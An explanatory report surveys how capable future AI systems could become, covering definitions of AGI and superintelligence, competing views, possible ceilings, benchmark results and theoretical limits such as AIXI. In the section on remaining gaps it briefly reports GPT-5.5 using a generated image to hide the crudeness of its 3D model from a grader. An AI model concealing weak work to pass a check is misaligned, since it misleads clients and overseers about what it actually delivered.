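# How Capable Could Future AI Systems Become?

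## The question and the range of answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already beat the best people at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers disagree about how capable these systems could become. Some expect today's methods to stall before they produce a generally competent machine. Others expect machines that out-think whole companies or scientific fields but still have to wait for experiments, materials and permission. A few believe a machine could come close to the best that the laws of physics allow.

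This disagreement is about how capable AI could become, which is a separate question from when. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala asks two questions: how much more capable than people AI could become, and how easily anyone could get it there, counting time and resources. Someone can consistently expect AI to improve slowly but eventually become enormously capable, or to improve quickly but soon stop. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even a very short burst of improvement might level off many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above its starting point.

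### Capability and power

In this report, capability means what a system can get done across tasks, given its tools, time and compute. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on capability, resources, access and other people's resistance. Two equally skilled negotiators with the same staff and hours have very different amounts of power if one represents a large country and the other a small one.

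How much power greater capability brings depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets achieved when more or better thinking goes into a task and all else stays the same. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows the idea from economics in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He suspects that the returns to intelligence are similarly limited in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

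### AGI and superintelligence

The debate often refers to two levels of capability. The lower one is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Such a system would not resemble an average person, because current models are already superhuman in many respects and the first AGI would be too.

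The farther landmark, superintelligence, has a longer history and a less settled meaning. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider public in 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, leading to a "technological singularity" beyond which he thought forecasting would fail. Neither man specified how far the machines would surpass people.

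Most later writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala reports that Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom described three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance exceeds anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than animals that never reach human abilities even with intensive training.

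Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) more strictly, as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. This excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. Roughly, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should finish at least ten times sooner. A group of that size is about as large as a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

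That definition gives the imagined experts only the technology of 2010. People with better tools are more capable, so without a fixed date the standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, people could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. The DeepMind paper also considers another test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the result. It rejects this test partly because it might be far harder to meet, since people who use AI well could keep improving the result long after the AI had surpassed what they could do alone.

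In their account, both landmarks sit on a continuum. The top of the continuum is a mathematical ideal, an agent with the best possible average score over all computable tasks. No real computer can run this agent.

### What digital minds have that brains lack

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least once many copies work together. They base this on properties of digital computers that grow with computing power and that biology cannot match. A program can take in several books in seconds, and more hardware lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet. A program can also move to a better computer, and anyone with the hardware can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause or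 restore the copies. The copies can pool their experience. Identical copies can even exchange the numerical adjustments that training makes to a network, whereas a person has to put a lesson into words, which the listener may misunderstand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put a number on the speed advantage in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose that the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. Taking a billion switches a second, the ratio is

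$$\frac{10^9}{10^3 \times 10^2} = 10^4,$$

so a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is an argument about what physics permits and not a forecast for any particular machine. It leaves out the computation by which a neuron "decides" to fire, for which, as they acknowledge, scientists have no agreed figure.

In Bostrom's terms, these advantages lead most directly to speed and collective superintelligence, but none of them guarantees quality superintelligence. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that running more instances of a system makes no single instance smarter, although a large organisation of them might be smarter. It also mentions drawbacks of digital systems, including that analog computation, the kind brains do, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep models and abstractions because they communicate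 so slowly, a pressure that a machine with fast input and output may never be under.

### Four views

Most published opinion falls near one of four positions. The names below were coined for this reference, and the people grouped under them don't use them. Some people's views fall between positions.

The early-plateau view is that current methods will stop improving before they reach general competence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that language models will ever reason reliably unless engineers combine them with explicit symbolic methods. Neither rules out machines as capable as people, and LeCun is working on a different design.

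On the low-returns view, AI may match or pass people, but further gains in intelligence soon make little difference in the real world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They liken AI to electricity and the internet, and treat it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think what matters is power rather than intelligence, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

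The bounded-superintelligence view is that AI can far exceed human abilities but will still be limited by the need for experiments and materials, by unpredictability and by opposition. The DeepMind paper takes this view, calling ASI "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Amodei does too. He expects something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reported that he used the phrase again in January 2026, this time to warn of a threat to national security.

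Yudkowsky and Soares hold the near-physical-limit view, that a superintelligence would approach the best that physics allows in thought and in technology. Human brains fall short of the physical limits in many ways, and they argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that machines would get near the limit in every one of them. They also argue that small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones, as they did for the Spanish conquistadors.

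These positions do not all answer the same question. LeCun and Marcus make a claim about one family of methods. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over what greater capability would make possible, and part of their case concerns pace. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan again based their argument about jobs on the slow steps between a new capability and its economic effect: building products, reorganising work and getting through regulation. Slow adoption would delay the effects of a very capable machine without making it less capable. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. In the same month, they and three co-authors wrote that evidence was mounting that AI agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods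 with little or no help.

Their comparison with AI-assisted people is relevant to how capable AI could become, but it is close to the test that the DeepMind researchers rejected. A machine could beat ten thousand experts working with 2010 technology and still gain something from human partners, in which case each camp would be right by its own measure. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic accepts the points about benchmarks, unreliability and slow adoption, but objects that the two still understate what AI will do.

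Amodei rejects both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, constraints from people, and physical law. He treats only physical law as absolute. Given time, he thinks, intelligent systems can get around much of the rest, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on live animals. Whether his "country" counts as ASI depends on the definition. A single copy would fall short of the DeepMind definition, but the whole population might meet it, since Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of instances as one ASI.

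The view of François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four answers. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since past some point further improvement hardly matters. He grants that clever individuals have not quite reached that bound. The DeepMind researchers also fall between answers. They see no fundamental theoretical barrier between today's methods and ASI, but they cannot rule out that serious shortcomings will soon appear.

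### Where a ceiling could lie

A ceiling is a level of capability that a system cannot pass, whatever sets the limit. Ord lists six places where a ceiling could be. The everyday comparisons used to illustrate them are this report's, not Ord's.

- Intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts, and it could lose an unfair game. A flawless chess player who starts without a queen should expect to lose to another flawless player.
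- Intelligence per unit of resource. The solar system has one star and the galaxy about 200 billion, and spreading to the others would be slow. If a mind that ran on a galaxy's energy would be smarter than one that ran on the Sun's, nobody will meet it for a very long time.
- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, much as the best possible vacuum-tube computer would fall short of a modern phone.
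- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power. A clerk who adds on his fingers improves with practice but never catches up with one who adds in columns.
- Training data. Nobody has written down a good deal of what people know. A system that has read every surgical textbook may have no idea how diseased tissue feels under a finger.
- An earlier stall. The AI that begins a process of self-improvement may lack something it needs to continue. If it can tune existing designs but cannot invent new ones, it stops when the tuning runs out.

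Progress stops at the lowest of these ceilings, but we can infer little about the others from its height. An engineer in 1950 might have correctly worked out the limits of vacuum tubes and still been quite wrong about the limits of computers. Similarly, if LeCun is right about language models, he has found a ceiling on one type of algorithm, and another type could pass it. Ord also infers that an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, and that different explosions might stop at different levels.

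A very high physical limit on AI capability does not show that any system will get near it. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord points out that even with unlimited computing power, current designs might plateau in fields where nobody has a reliable way to grade the answers.

Some writers argue that the world's unpredictability limits how capable AI can become. Sotala replies that limits to prediction exist but do not imply that humans are close to them. The distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance at a task is called headroom, and it may be zero in noughts and crosses and very large in drug design. Even where a single mind has little headroom, AI systems could still gain from being copied and run faster. Chollet could be right that intelligence has a limit, as the roundness of a ball does, and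 a million fast copies of a system near that limit could still do what no person can.

Known physical and mathematical limits are also hard to turn into predictions. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light, the pace of experiments that no one can simulate, and problems that no algorithm can solve. They admit that the list does not settle whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

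Different possible limits on AI therefore call for different evidence. Tests of current systems mostly help identify limits that come from the type of algorithm and the training data, while mathematical proofs and physical calculations help identify limits that no change of design could remove. Games, and trials that compare AI with people at persuasion and forecasting, give some indication of how much room there is above human performance. History and economics provide evidence about how much greater intelligence helps, and growth models address whether self-improvement would stall early. Chaos theory addresses the limits of prediction, engineering analysis addresses what a superintelligence could build and control, and surveys record what experts expect.

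## Tests of what current systems can and cannot do

If the early-plateau view is right and today's methods lack something that general competence requires, scores on tests of the missing ability should level off below the human score, however much training and computing power developers add. Researchers have built several tests of abilities they believed AI lacked. Scores on most of these tests have since risen quickly, but what a score means often depends on how the testers ran the system.

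### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. People can solve every game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished. A system that needs many more actions scores poorly even if it finishes.

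No leading model reached 1% when the test launched. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, later scored 7.8%. In September 2026 its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The two set-ups differ in how much the model can remember. Testers connect a model to a game through a program called a harness, which shows it the state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that memory affects scores. In the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh. Once the record passed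 175,000 characters, it also began to lose its oldest moves. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The same article criticised a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

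Astra, in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, a term it reserves for a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

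### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to ordinary work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika et al. (2025) collected real projects from freelancers, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's finished work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

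In October 2025 the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, such as childlike drawings, videos that broke off early, or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%. On the 10 November leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, as reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

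Some of that rise came from improvements to the agents' set-up. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the set-up of July 2026, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and $50 to spend, or $150 for the expensive Fable 5. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Tools and time count towards a system's capability, but because of these additions, the rise in scores overstates how much the underlying models improved.

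The Center for AI Safety now says that the automation rate doubles every three months. That pace cannot last long, since two more doublings from 41.3% would pass 100%. The index excludes physical work, dealings with clients and jobs whose results take months to judge, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI can do them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not imply that AI can do all the work of a digital profession.

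### Long tasks, reliability and research

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on tasks drawn mostly from software and research engineering, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate. The curve can be written as

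$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $h$ is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls $h$ the 50% time horizon. It was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the test can no longer show whether progress is continuing or slowing.

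A model that fails half the time is of limited use on its own. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1. That was roughly the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5 when METR first measured it later that year, at 4 hours 49 minutes against 27 minutes. With $\beta$ at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes, though this extrapolates the curve well beyond the range where the data are good. Sceptics can fairly point to the gap between horizons as a sign that something is missing, but the 80% horizon is growing too. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that it was doubling about every four months.

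Time horizons also may not apply to other kinds of work. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, tasks that a skilled person does quickly.

Research is harder to score, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers and had each paper's authors judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two case studies cannot establish a success rate, and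 stronger models have appeared since. Still, the results fit the pattern in the freelance work, where agents often produced something that ran but wasn't good enough.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Sceptics have argued that such failures reveal a defect that more training won't fix. The best-known evidence came from an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested how much those steps help. They worried that models had already seen the answers to standard mathematics questions, so they chose four puzzles that they could make steadily harder without changing the rules.

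In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

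Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond that, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Two results suggest that too little reasoning was not the only cause. Reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, although they were well below their token limit. And when the researchers supplied the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

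Marcus took the paper as strong support for his argument since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems resembling their training data and break down outside it. He pointed out that a computer program from 1957 could solve the Tower of Hanoi, and argued that a system that can't execute a known procedure is a poor candidate for general intelligence. He granted that people also make mistakes on long versions of the puzzle, but argued that we build machines partly to do better than people.

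*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a rebuttal by Alex Lawsen with the model Claude Opus as co-author, appeared within days and made two main objections. The first was that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which had no solution because the boat held only three people. The second was that models were reaching their output limit on the Tower of Hanoi, and some wrote that they would stop listing moves to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. He later said that the rebuttal had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

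The River Crossing objection is right, but the objection about output length is only partly right. Apple allowed 64,000 tokens (word fragments). At roughly ten tokens a move, that is enough to write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks, which takes 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which takes 8,191. That limit cannot by itself explain why models failed at eight or ten disks.

Later experiments support this. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). When the River Crossing puzzles had solutions, a reasoning model could handle more than 100 pairs. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when allowed to solve the puzzle in stages.

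LeCun had offered a general explanation for failures like this. If a model has a probability $e$ of going wrong at each step and never recovers, its chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle is about 36%, and for a million moves it is effectively zero. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that errors stay uncorrected. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. They split it into 1,048,575 single moves, put each move to several copies of a small, cheap model, and accepted an answer once it was far enough ahead in the vote. The instructions included the strategy, so this tested carrying out a plan rather than finding one, but carrying out the plan was where the models Apple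 tested had failed.

Apple found a weakness in single models working unaided in 2025, but did not show a limit for systems that combine such models. The models in those systems can check each other's work or write a program to do the repetitive part.

### Mathematics in 2026

The collapse on children's puzzles is hard to reconcile with AI's later results in mathematics. FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, uses unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. Mathematicians wrote the hardest level, Tier 4, as research-grade problems that could occupy a specialist for weeks, so there is no ordinary human score. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. By then Epoch had found errors in a large share of the problems and corrected the test, and it agreed that Tier 4 had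 nothing left to measure.

The people who set those problems know the answers, but AI systems have also been tried on the several hundred open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, objected that the model had found existing solutions in the literature that he had not known about. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof system from the company Harmonic produced a new proof for problem 728, and a computer checked it. The mathematician Terence Tao has cautioned that successes like this come mostly from obscure problems that few people had seriously tried.

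OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In September 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had made a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof of "finite-time blowup" in the forced version of the problem, meaning that a smooth flow can break down after a limited time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model.

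Some of these results have been checked more thoroughly than others. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step, so mathematicians need only confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI warns that the other manuscripts may contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, and the versions that ask for a breakdown do allow an outside force if it is smooth enough. But the rules also require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no claim from 2026 can have met them yet. Genewein and colleagues are also cautious about other recent results, referring to "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain computing problems are.

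Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that in testing the new model solved two open problems in black-hole physics and produced a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Turning a known proof into code requires few new ideas but an enormous amount of accurate work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a five-year project in 2024 to formalize much of the same proof.

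The computer-checked proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't reason reliably about anything new, even if much of the unchecked work turns out to be wrong. Someone who expects AI progress to plateau early can still reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because a wrong proof fails the check and the system can try again.

### Explanations for the remaining gaps

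That reply fits Ord's point that AI might plateau in fields where nobody can reliably grade the answers, and it would explain why systems that prove theorems still fail at floor plans. The tests on freelance projects give this some support. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the projects and tuned it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used a picture from an image generator to hide how crude its 3D model was, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

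A biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 revealed a similar weakness. Anthropic's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking a minor variation on existing work for something new. The model was clearly useful, since graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

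The lack of an automatic check has slowed progress on some kinds of work but has not stopped it. The automation rate on freelance work, as graded by people, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Either skills from problems that programs can check carry over to other work, or developers have found ways to train on human judgement.

Another explanation is that models lack what researchers call continual learning: they stop learning once developers release them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued this in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). An employee becomes valuable over months of small corrections, while a model starts every job with the abilities it had on the first day. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions.

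The usual reply to Patel's objection is that a model can keep what it learns in its notes and working memory, without any change to the network. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how well this can work within a game, and how much a system loses without it, but they don't show that notes can replace months of experience. An agent has at most 24 hours for each freelance project, and METR cannot reliably measure tasks that would take a person more than about 16 hours, so these tests provide little evidence about the objection. Developers can also train a new version every few months and give its lessons to every copy at once, though that is a clumsy way for a model to learn one office's habits.

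LeCun's explanation concerns the data models learn from. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Most of what the child learns about objects, space and cause and effect is never written down, so a system that only predicts text would lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that it can use to plan. Astra's play is evidence against the stronger versions of this claim. It reduced each unfamiliar game to compact rules, predicted what would happen and planned accordingly. But those games are flat grids that reach the model as text, so they provide little evidence about whether it could handle physical objects such as a slippery plate.

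The last explanation is an "abstraction barrier". On this view, a model trained on human writing inherits human concepts and can combine them very skillfully, but it cannot form fundamentally new ones. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a relevant test: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied how well AI models handle abstractions. She and Martha Lewis gave models and people letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" and then repeated the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. People did nearly as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did much worse. In 2025, Mitchell and other colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 could match people's accuracy on a set of visual puzzles presented as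 text. But when asked for the rule behind each answer, o3 was more likely than people to give one based on superficial features that happened to work. These results suggest that even a nearly perfect score doesn't by itself show that a model understands the task.

Astra invented its own shorthand for each game, with symbols for the parts and their movements. This is only weak evidence against the abstraction barrier, because ARC Prize deliberately built the games from basic ideas that people already share. The mathematics is better evidence, since some proofs may contain new ideas that mathematicians go on to use, though it will take years to find out. It is also unclear how much an inability to form new concepts would limit an AI system. Human scientists get most of their concepts from other people, and a system that could only recombine existing ideas might still outperform large groups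 of experts if it did so across every field at once.

### Limits that sceptics named

Some sceptics have made claims specific enough to check. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a far larger language model would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. In May of that year, Marcus listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. Three of them appear below with other claims from this section.

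| Date | Limit | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun: text alone won't teach a model that an object moves with its table | Fell by 2023, when GPT-4 could answer such questions |
| May 2022 | Marcus: no AI will turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Largely fallen if the claims of OpenAI and Anthropic hold; "arbitrary" remains unproven |
| May 2022 | Marcus: no AI will reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Open; agents handle much larger programs, but not reliably without bugs |
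| May 2022 | Marcus: no AI will work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Stands |
| June 2025 | Apple: reasoning collapses on long puzzles | Fell for systems that vote on each move or write programs; held for single models in the 2025 reruns |
| June 2025 | Patel: models don't learn on the job as people do | Stands, with notes as a partial substitute |
| March 2026 | ARC Prize: AI will need more actions than people to learn a new game | Fell in September 2026 |
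| July 2026 | Center for AI Safety: AI falls short of professional quality on most freelance projects | Stands; the best system fails on 58.7% |

When an AI system gets past a supposed limit, it shows that the limit did not hold for the methods it used, but those methods have changed over time. The language models of 2022 mostly predicted text. Their successors also train on problems with checkable answers, keep notes, run programs and review their own work. Marcus has some grounds to say that a model that writes a small program to solve a maze is the mixture of neural network and symbols he asked for. Text prediction alone may well have had the limits that sceptics saw in it, but developers added other methods before anyone could be sure.

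The record is also a biased sample. People tend to name limits they know how to test, and developers then work hard on whatever the tests measure. Abilities that are difficult to test, such as good judgement over several years, rarely appear on a list like this one. Once scores reach 100%, a test also can't show how much more a system could improve.

The remaining limits are also weak evidence of a ceiling. In October 2025, a score of 2.5% on the freelance index made AI look stuck near zero. The early-plateau view would have much stronger support if a score stayed flat through several generations of models while developers kept adding computing power and improving the tools. Researchers have repeated some of the tests here on successive models, and none has yet shown that pattern.

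## Mathematical proofs about learning and computing machines

Tests show what existing systems can do. A mathematical proof can establish that no system of a certain kind will ever exceed some limit, however much its developers spend. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and most disputes about these proofs concern whether real machines satisfy them. If a proof also applies to people, it can't show that machines must fall short of human intelligence, though it may still establish a limit on both.

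### The top of the scale

Genewein and colleagues' continuum of machine intelligence rests on a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer program could generate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
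- $\mu$ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.

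The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

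Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and works out which plan would earn the most reward on average across them. No computer can do this, because some of the candidate programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, which considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps. Each action would still take on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps, and for programs of 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

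AIXI is optimal on average, but not in every world. For example, two equally simple worlds might each have two doors. In one, the left door leads to endless reward and the right door to a locked room with none. In the other, the doors are swapped. An agent has no evidence about which world it is in before its first choice, so either door would trap it without reward in one of them. Genewein and colleagues add that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is certain only when the set of tasks is broad enough.

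The average also depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies from one language to another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed habit for as long as the habit earns a little reward. A real system's score is also hard to measure. Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a computer can only approach the true score in the limit. They estimated it by generating random short programs and using them as environments.

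The theory does establish that learning from data has a best possible speed. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff, whose work AIXI builds on, proved a bound for the ideal predictor of a sequence of zeros and ones. If $p_t$ is the predictor's probability that the next digit is a one, and $q_t$ is the true probability, then over an endless sequence

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(p_t - q_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu).$$

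For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to less than 347, however long the sequence is. People face the same limits on learning as machines.

How far people fall short of AIXI is unknown. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1, but this doesn't imply that people are near the limit of practical ability. A task that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about $10^{-301}$, so learning to do it would hardly change an agent's score.

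### The halting problem and Gödel's theorems

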